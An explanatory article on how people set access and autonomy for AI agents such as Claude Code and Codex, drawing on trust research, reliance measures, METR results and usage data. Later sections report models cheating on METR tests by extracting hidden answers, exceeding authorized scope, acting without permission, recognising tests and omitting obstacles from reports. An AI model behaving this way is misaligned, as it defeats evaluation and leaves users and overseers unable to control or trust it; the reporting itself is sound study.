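# How much autonomy people give AI agents that can act in their systems, and why

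## What a user decides when giving an agent access

An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to take actions with tools, like editing files, sending mail or running commands on a computer. Because an agent does more than give an answer that the user can read and then judge, the user has to settle, beforehand or along the way, what it may do in their systems. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of students using such an agent, describes this as a new task for users, who must decide what to delegate, how much autonomy to grant and when to step in.

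Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in the mailbox and pay it. The user has at least four decisions to make. The first is whether the agent can read the whole mailbox, including medical letters and password resets, or only a folder of bills. The second is what it can change, since it may need to save the attachment, move the message, or add the plumber to the list of payees. The third is what it can send. It has to send the payment, but it might also send the plumber a note that the money is on its way, which the user never mentioned. The fourth is whether the agent must stop and ask before every step, only before the payment, only when the sum is large or the payee is new, or never.

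The first three decisions concern access, which is what the agent can technically read, change or send. The last concerns autonomy, which is how much the agent may do within its access before a person approves or checks it. Pochampally and colleagues compare these decisions, taken together, to a small program, a "delegation policy" that the user writes for the agent. They say current agents give users no good language for writing it. That is overstated for coding agents, which let users set rules for single actions.

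### From read-only to no check

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have detailed public documentation of their settings. Both are designed for coding rather than for tasks like paying a plumber, but they can connect to outside services, and their settings cover the usual range of options.

Read-only is the most cautious mode. According to *Sandbox*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, an agent in this mode can inspect files but cannot edit them or run commands without approval. For example, it could find an invoice and report the amount and due date, and the user would make the payment.

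One step up, the agent may act but needs the user's approval for each action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the agent reads freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Each time it stops, it shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve that one action. Our invoice example might produce three or four prompts, one of which matters much more than the others.

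Standing rules let the user answer such questions once, in advance. A rule can allow a type of action, forbid it, or require a prompt. The user might allow searches of the mailbox, require a prompt for payments, and forbid deleting mail. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also describes ready-made bundles of rules, such as a mode that lets file edits and common file commands run freely but still prompts for most other commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a built-in rule that any action a connected service labels as destructive always needs the user's approval. A payment would not trigger that rule if the people who wrote the connection to the bank had left off the label.

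In an automated check, a second model takes the person's place in approving actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model, called the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. The last of these matters when the agent reads a mailbox, since anyone can send mail there. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but its *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, so Anthropic makes the choice for users who never open the settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration, used for the company's own staff, that sends approval requests to an automated reviewer.

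At the most permissive setting, the user checks little or nothing before the agent acts. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions, which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where mistakes stay contained. Even in this mode, Claude Code still asks for approval wherever the user has set a rule requiring it. With this setting, the agent finds the invoice, pays it and perhaps writes to the plumber, and the user finds out afterwards from the bank statement.

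Many people would skip the permission settings and add "ask me before you pay" to the request, but that instruction doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Anthropic explains that the software around the model enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

### Access and autonomy are different quantities

OpenAI and Anthropic both divide the range above into two settings. The sandbox, a bounded environment in which the agent's commands run, determines what the agent can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI calls these "different controls", and Anthropic makes the same distinction between its sandbox and its permission modes.

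A user can set an agent's access and autonomy separately. One user gives the agent wide access but little autonomy, connecting it to the whole mailbox and the main bank account but insisting on approving every step. Another gives it a folder of bills and a prepaid card with 200 euros on it and tells it never to ask. The second user can lose at most the 200 euros and whatever information the folder reveals, even though that arrangement sounds more reckless. The first could lose everything in the account by carelessly approving a single step. Limiting access limits the size of the loss. Limiting autonomy gives the user a chance to prevent it, but how good that chance is depends on how carefully they check each approval request.

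By default, when working locally, Codex edits files in the project folder and runs routine commands there without asking, with network access off. OpenAI says this spares users "approval fatigue" and lets them rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. The first reason is convenient for OpenAI, which gains when people let its product run. The second is sound regardless of OpenAI's interests, as long as the sandbox enforces those limits.

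The sandbox and the approval prompts interact when Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox. Codex asks the user, and approval allows that action. A user who approves many of these requests is granting access one action at a time, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Full access in Codex means no sandbox and no approval prompts, and the app's permissions menu offers these two settings as a single choice.

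### Trust and reliance

None of these settings measures trust, which here means the user's expectation that the agent will serve their aims when they could be harmed if it doesn't. Reliance is what the user does when they let the agent act or accept its work without checking.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research older than language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed studies of autopilots, ship navigation and process control, and explained trust using a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, lack of time and the effort of engaging the automation can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

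*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about managers and employees, places trust one step closer to action. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It also distinguishes trust from acting on it, because only acting involves risk. In the model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, so a user whose trust in an agent stays the same might let it pay a bill of 40 euros but not one of 40,000.

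A user may distrust an agent and still rely on it heavily. A bookkeeper with sixty invoices on the last day of the month may expect the agent to get one or two wrong, but turn off the approval prompts anyway because checking each payment would take all evening. Someone else may fully trust the agent but pay the plumber by hand because connecting the bank account takes longer than making the payment. Mayer and colleagues add the case in which outside controls remove the user's risk. If the bank refunds every mistaken payment, for example, the user needs little trust to let almost any agent pay.

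*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies in which people say they trust an AI system but then don't use it. It describes the opposite pattern, in which people rely on a system they say they don't trust, as less explored, with evidence only now emerging. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Taking advice on a moral dilemma is quite different from letting an agent make a bank transfer, but the result is a reason not to infer what people do from what they say.

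A user can also grant an agent very little autonomy on paper but rely on it almost completely, for example by choosing Manual mode and approving every prompt without reading it. A log of settings is therefore evidence about autonomy, partial evidence about reliance, and weak evidence about trust. Mayer and colleagues recommended that researchers in their field measure risk taking by observing behaviour, treating monitoring as a sign of not taking risks, and measure trust by asking people what they are willing to risk.

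### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that people look for when deciding whom to trust. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is a perceived desire to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

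In the invoice example, ability covers finding the right message and paying the right sum. It does not automatically cover noticing that the invoice is forged, which is a different skill. Mayer and colleagues say that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?" Integrity is harder to transfer to software, but Pochampally and colleagues propose treating the quality of an agent's output as ability and its respect for the limits of its authorization as integrity. An agent that pays the correct sum to the correct plumber but skips the approval the user wanted shows ability but not integrity. Benevolence fits least well. The agent may behave helpfully, but a company with a profit motive designed it to do so, and the definition of benevolence excludes that motive.

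Lee and See offer a parallel set for machines. Performance is what the automation does and how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits their intent. They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively, though the fit is loose in places. For instance, the correct payment that skipped the user's approval is a failure of integrity even if every step of the agent's method was sound.

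Most users see only an agent's performance and infer its process and purpose. An agent that has paid twenty invoices correctly may have compared each account number with earlier payments to the same supplier, or it may have copied the number from the latest message. Both methods give the same results on honest invoices, but only the first would prevent payment on a forged one, and the user can't tell from the record which method the agent uses. Lee and See similarly note that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile. A coding agent used as a bookkeeper is also working outside the purpose its designers mainly had in mind, however well it handled the first twenty invoices.

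People don't always base their initial trust in automation on its track record. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which a written description of the automation's purpose gave operators a high level of faith in it at the outset. Users can likewise trust an agent because of its product page before they have seen it work.

### Whether software can be trusted at all

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Some philosophers would say the same of someone who uses the invoice agent. Everett and colleagues report this argument, including one critic's dismissal of trust in AI as "conceptual nonsense". On this view, genuine trust depends on the trusted party's capacity for goodwill or for responding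 to a commitment, and a language model has neither capacity. We can therefore rely on it as we rely on a chair, but it is a mistake, perhaps a dangerous one, to say we trust it.

Everett and colleagues answer that this may all be correct, but how people actually treat these systems is a separate question. The evidence is that people treat them as social partners, applying social rules to machines and seeing personalities in them. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See had taken a middle position two decades earlier. They held that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people attribute motives to it more readily as it becomes more sophisticated and begins to speak.

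People do treat human and automated partners differently, though. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump to a partner. They were told the partner was either an automatic controller or another operator, but it was the same automatic controller in both cases. Trust in the partner was a stronger predictor of handing over control when participants thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, their decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared. The experimenters suggested that this is because people share responsibility with a human colleague but keep it for themselves when the partner is a machine.

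The reply therefore establishes that trust in an agent is a real state of mind, which researchers can study and which can affect what people permit. That trust may still be misplaced, and the philosophers' objection about responsibility largely holds. Everett and colleagues warn that talk of trustworthy AI can shift attention from the developers to the system. If the plumber's money goes to a forger, the agent cannot repay it, so the loss falls on the user, the bank or the company that made the agent. A user who wonders whether the agent "means well" would do better to ask that about the company.

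## How calibrated trust differs from blind trust

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how dependable an agent is for the action in question, while blind trust stays the same whether or not the agent deserves it. For example, a bookkeeper and a café owner both switch off the approval prompts for the same invoice agent. The bookkeeper first compared forty of its payments with the bills, found no mistakes, and still checks a few each month. The café owner switched the prompts off because they were annoying. As long as the agent works well, the two users' settings and bank statements look alike. If the agent got worse, the bookkeeper would find the errors and turn the prompts back on, while the café owner would leave them off.

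### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. If an agent pays 95 invoices in 100 correctly, a user who expects 95 is well calibrated. A user who expects all 100 overtrusts it, and one who expects 70 undertrusts it and may keep paying invoices by hand. People made both mistakes with automation before language models existed. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

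Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a user tries three agents that correctly pay 99, 90 and 60 of every 100 invoices, and she expects each to get about 90 right. Her trust has poor resolution because it barely changes across a wide range of capability, and she is right about the middle agent only by luck.

Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis against capability on the horizontal, with perfect calibration as the diagonal. Blind trust would be a flat line, because it does not change with capability. That line crosses the diagonal somewhere, so blind trust is not always overtrust. The café owner may trust his agent exactly as much as its capability warrants today, and lose money only when the provider changes the model or somebody sends a forged invoice.

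Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A user with high functional specificity lets the invoice agent fill in the sums but checks the account number of every new payee, because spotting a forgery is a different skill. A user with low functional specificity trusts the whole agent equally. A user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as conditions change, so they check more during a week when a wave of fake invoices reaches the mailbox, even though the agent's long-run record is still good.

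People's trust seems to have only moderate resolution and specificity. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. When their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, this predicted an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, prescribes.

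Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since the same model does all three tasks and its performance on one is some evidence about the others. The slow updating is more worrying for someone whose agent has just got worse. Still, participants only accepted or rejected answers, and none had an agent acting in their own accounts.

A trusting disposition also differs from blind trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest investigating whether trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

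### What an approval rate leaves out

Trust is blind if the user would have acted the same way with a worse agent. A high approval rate is not enough to tell whether this is the case, because most of the agent's proposals may be fine.

Suppose the bookkeeper and the café owner turn the prompts back on, and the agent proposes 1,000 actions to each, of which 20 are bad. The bookkeeper reads the prompts and stops 18 bad actions and, by mistake, 12 good ones. The café owner rejects 30 actions more or less at random, including 1 bad one and 29 good ones. Both approve 97% of the proposals, but she stops 90% of the bad actions and allows almost 99% of the good ones, while he stops 5% of the bad and allows 97% of the good.

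Both shares are necessary, since a user who rejects everything stops every bad action but gets no work out of the agent. Adding the shares also helps check whether a user is telling good actions from bad. A user who ignores what the action is, whether by approving everything, rejecting everything or tossing a coin, will reject good and bad actions at the same rate, so the share of bad actions stopped and the share of good actions allowed will add up to about 100%. The café owner's shares add up to 102% and the bookkeeper's to 189%.

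The user at the start of this section switched the prompts off, after which she stops nothing, so her decision needs a different comparison. The test is whether she would have left the prompts on if some of the forty payments had been wrong. Researchers can rarely tell this from one user's log, but they can study it by varying how good the agent is, or by planting mistakes and seeing who finds them.

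### A published measure of appropriate reliance

Most measures of this kind come from studies of advice, where an AI suggests an answer and a person decides whether to take it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that to improve on the AI, people must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct, which people often fail to do.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected to simply counting how often people follow correct advice. If someone already had the right answer and the AI agreed, following it involved no judgement about the AI. They therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice, then allow a change. They discard the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and compute two ratios from the rest:

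RAIR (relative AI reliance) = Σ CAIR / Σ CA

RSR (relative self-reliance) = Σ CSR / Σ IA

CA is the number of cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, and CAIR is the number of those in which the person switched to the correct answer. IA is the number of cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was incorrect, and CSR is the number of those in which the person kept the right answer. Someone who was wrong at first in ten cases where the advice was correct, and switched to the correct answer in six, has a RAIR of 0.6. If they were also right at first in five cases where the advice was incorrect, and kept their answer in four, their RSR is 0.8. Perfect reliance would be 1 on both measures, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical goal because some AI errors follow no pattern people could recognise.

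They tested the measure on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. Without these explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. With them, RAIR rose to 38.87%, just at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05), and RSR changed little, to 69.45%.

The two ratios together suggest that the group without explanations could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the group's high RSR as a sign that they could. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they mostly stood by their first answers. They switched to the AI's answer 29.59% of the time if it was correct and 28.13% of the time if it was wrong, which is nearly what switching at random would produce. The group with explanations did a little better, switching in about 39% of the cases where they should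 have and 31% of those where they should not. The setting was hard for both groups because the experimenters chose the sixteen reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, though it was right about 86% of reviews in general, and participants got no feedback after two practice rounds.

A single overall score posed a similar problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a later experiment on advice from an AI that combines several types of input. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experimenters warn against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

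Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, counts the approach of Schemmer and colleagues as one of three main ones and finds little work on whether any of them is valid across different fields. That approach is also hard to apply to agents, because people seldom write down what they would do before a permission prompt appears. A study could ask them to, for instance by having the bookkeeper enter the plumber's account number before she sees the agent's. In ordinary use, it is easier to measure the shares of bad actions stopped and good actions allowed, provided someone finds out afterwards which actions were bad.

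### When a check is worth its cost

Even a perfectly calibrated user should not check everything. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the chance that a check catches a wrong action, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays c for certain and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because some errors get past. Checking is cheaper when

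c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

Trust enters this rule through p, which matters as much as the loss L. Calibrated trust means having roughly the right p for each action.

The following figures are invented. A check takes ten seconds of a person's time at $72 an hour, so c is $0.20. The attentive reviewer catches 90% of wrong actions. The inattentive one catches 14%, about the same share as people caught in a test of permission prompts described later.

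| Action | p | L | Expected loss with no check | Loss avoided by a check, d = 0.9 | Loss avoided by a check, d = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible edit | 0.01 | $5 | $0.05 | $0.045 | $0.007 |
| Email | 0.02 | $200 | $4.00 | $3.60 | $0.56 |
| Bulk deletion | 0.001 | $1,000 | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.14 |

A prompt is never worthwhile for the edit, because even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $0.05 for $0.20 worth of attention. A prompt for the email is worthwhile with either reviewer. For the bulk deletion, it is worthwhile only with the attentive reviewer, who avoids $0.90 of expected loss, while the inattentive reviewer avoids $0.14.

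Letting the agent delete freely still carries an expected loss of $1.00 per deletion for the inattentive user, who can reduce it in other ways. If a backup cuts the loss from $1,000 to $20 (the time it takes to restore the files), the expected loss falls to two cents without a prompt. The attentive reviewer with no backup still has an expected loss of ten cents after spending twenty cents on the check. Limiting the agent to a folder worth $100 also reduces the expected loss, to ten cents per deletion at the same error rate. Backups take some effort to set up, but one backup covers every later deletion and still works when the user is tired.

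The rule leaves some things out. An inattentive reviewer may click in two seconds rather than ten, which costs $0.04. Even the deletion prompt then pays for itself, though $0.86 of the $1 expected loss remains. A check can also stop good actions by mistake, and the value of that lost work should count as a cost. Expected loss is also a poor guide to losses a person could not recover from. Someone whose only copy of ten years of photographs is in the folder has good reason to want more protection than the expected loss suggests.

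The catch rate d also depends on what the prompt shows. If it shows only "Pay 180 euros to Miller Plumbing", even a careful reader can't tell that the account number belongs to a forger.

### Why the right level is hard to know

At d = 0.9, the bulk deletion is worth checking whenever the agent gets more than about 1 in 4,500 deletions wrong. No ordinary user can measure an error rate that low. The forty correct payments let the bookkeeper rule out an error rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, assuming they were typical of later payments. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 4,500 with the same confidence, she would have to watch the agent make roughly 13,500 deletions without a mistake.

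She might look for published test results instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The 80% horizon is the same measure for a success rate of 80%. A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can safely work alone.

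Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours. So the model can handle two days' work if a user accepts failure half the time, but half a day's at most if the user accepts failure only one time in five.

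Someone who lets an agent delete files will accept far less failure than one in five. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the 50% figure does not address reliable performance at all, and he is right that users need to know how reliable an agent is. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and the result would depend heavily on its choice of method and on any faulty tasks. It expects the trend to look similar at higher success rates, but a user cannot get an agent's current error rate from a trend.

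Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. METR looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user would need to know which tasks belong to each group to trust the agent fully on the first and never on the second, because the average success rate is wrong for most of the tasks.

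The tasks also differ from everyday work. METR's are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and results a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam compares such benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is an estimate because he adjusted it upward to account for unclear or unsolvable requests, but even a large error in it would leave a wide gap between the benchmarks and the company figures.

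METR changed its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, describes longer, more open-ended tasks on which models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models also designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. An agent's coding record is therefore a doubtful guide to whether it will recognise a suspicious invoice.

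Tests also do not always separate an agent's ability from its willingness to stay within what the user has authorized. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's text before publication, but it had little reason to want the cheating reported.

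More capable models are not necessarily better at staying within scope. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement promoting the new model, reported the company's own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within scope and authorization, and on how it told users about its work.

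Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. The same persistence that helps an agent pay more invoices may also lead it to pay one without approval. Someone who judged GPT-6.1 Astra only by how many tasks it finished would have trusted it more just as it became less reliable at staying within its limits.

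OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. The new version performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves in someone's mailbox. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. If the bookkeeper relies on the agent's own reports to decide how much to check next month, she may never hear about the payments it had trouble with.

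## How Claude Code users loosen their settings over time

The bookkeeper switched off her permission prompts after checking forty payments against the bills. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed published usage records on whether people in general give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, though it sells Claude Code and gains when customers let the agent do more.

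### How Anthropic measured autonomy

Anthropic used records from late 2025 and early 2026 of Claude Code sessions, which it can follow from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic can't join those calls into sessions, so its findings about how behavior varies with users' experience all come from Claude Code, where nearly all the work is programming. For privacy reasons, no researcher read the sessions. Claude judged how complex each task was and why people had interrupted, and Anthropic checked these judgements against internal data where it could.

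The study also timed the agent's turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These longest turns shortened somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

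Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model shortens turns even if users give it as much freedom as before, and waiting lengthens them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics, describes one of the longest Claude Code runs, which lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Jellyfish also reports that people were barely involved in 83% of the longest turns, but this is nearly true by definition because a turn in its data ends when a person steps in.

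### From approving to watching

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. This can go together with more automatic approval, because someone who has switched off the approval prompts can't refuse a bad command before it runs and has to watch the work and press stop instead.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can take, from most to least control: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In these terms, Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approver towards observer but still step in, and concludes that they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

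Auto-approval and interruption rates could also both rise if experienced users stopped watching some sessions and interrupted the others more often, which would be less reassuring. Suppose they auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but keep approval prompts on in the other 60% and interrupt 15% of turns there. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%, even though nobody is watching the auto-approved sessions. Telling the two explanations apart would require the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions.

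Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. They stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If these shares hold for experienced users, that group interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3 turns out of 100.

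Independent records show fewer interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, so the sample may differ from Anthropic's customers.

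Baumann and colleagues also found that after a turn had ended, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. The interruption rate therefore excludes most of the oversight in these sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites earlier interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together, monitoring the work as it happens and reviewing it afterwards. Interruptions mainly capture monitoring, so a developer who never interrupts but reads every changed line before accepting it may be more careful than one who interrupts twice an hour.

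Some users seem to choose when to interrupt the agent. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the step in which the agent presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns. At that point, the user can read one page and still change the whole job.

The agent can also hand control back by asking a question. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted. When Claude stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses a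 special question tool, while Anthropic had Claude classify why turns ended, which could also count questions written as ordinary text. Neither count measures whether the agent asked at the right moments.

### What else could raise the auto-approve rate

The auto-approve rate could double without anyone changing their settings. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, and 20 always auto-approve while 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave before their 750th session and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 users auto-approve, so the rate rises from 20% to 40%.

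The rise in Anthropic's data may well partly reflect which users reach high session counts. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such people are unusual and may have been less cautious from the start. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from people changing their minds.

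The tasks people use Claude Code for also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers roughly 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent running and deploying software grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A user's 750th session comes months after the first, so a curve based on experience also reflects whatever else changed over those months, including the models.

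Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, gave it larger jobs over a similar period. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, estimated how long users' requests would take an experienced human. The share of individual users who made at least one request worth eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample included only users who let OpenAI train on their data. The study measured how much work people delegate, not how closely they supervise it, so it can't confirm that Codex users also loosened their settings.

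Larger jobs make it harder to approve every step. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Someone who would approve five steps one at a time may auto-approve a 200-step job without trusting the agent any more.

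People may also get tired of permission prompts. Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of them, which could mean that the agent is dependable or that users have stopped reading the prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they had approved code they did not fully understand. This is an association, so it may be that poorly understood code makes supervision more demanding.

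If people relaxed their settings out of trust rather than fatigue, they should tighten them again when the agent does bad work. In an interview for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer described removing his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. His trust evidently still depended on the agent's performance. A single interview can't show how common this is, and average autonomy can rise steadily even while many people tighten their settings.

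The product's defaults matter too. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so some newcomers probably approved by hand only because they hadn't found the alternative, as Anthropic notes. Auto mode began to replace manual approval as the default in August 2026.

The one firm finding is that people who have used Claude Code a lot run more of their sessions without approving each action. Growing trust is probably part of the reason, but the curve can't show how large a part.

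### Settings in June 2026

Users can also loosen their settings without turning on full auto-approve. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports from a survey that developers want strict oversight for some files or actions and much lighter oversight for others. Standing rules are meant to let users make that distinction, but June 2026 figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many users write rules too broad to make it.

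Of the people actively using the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that allows shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. That share was rising by 5 percentage points about every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs code. The wording suggests that both figures are shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers instead, about half of the rule-writers did.

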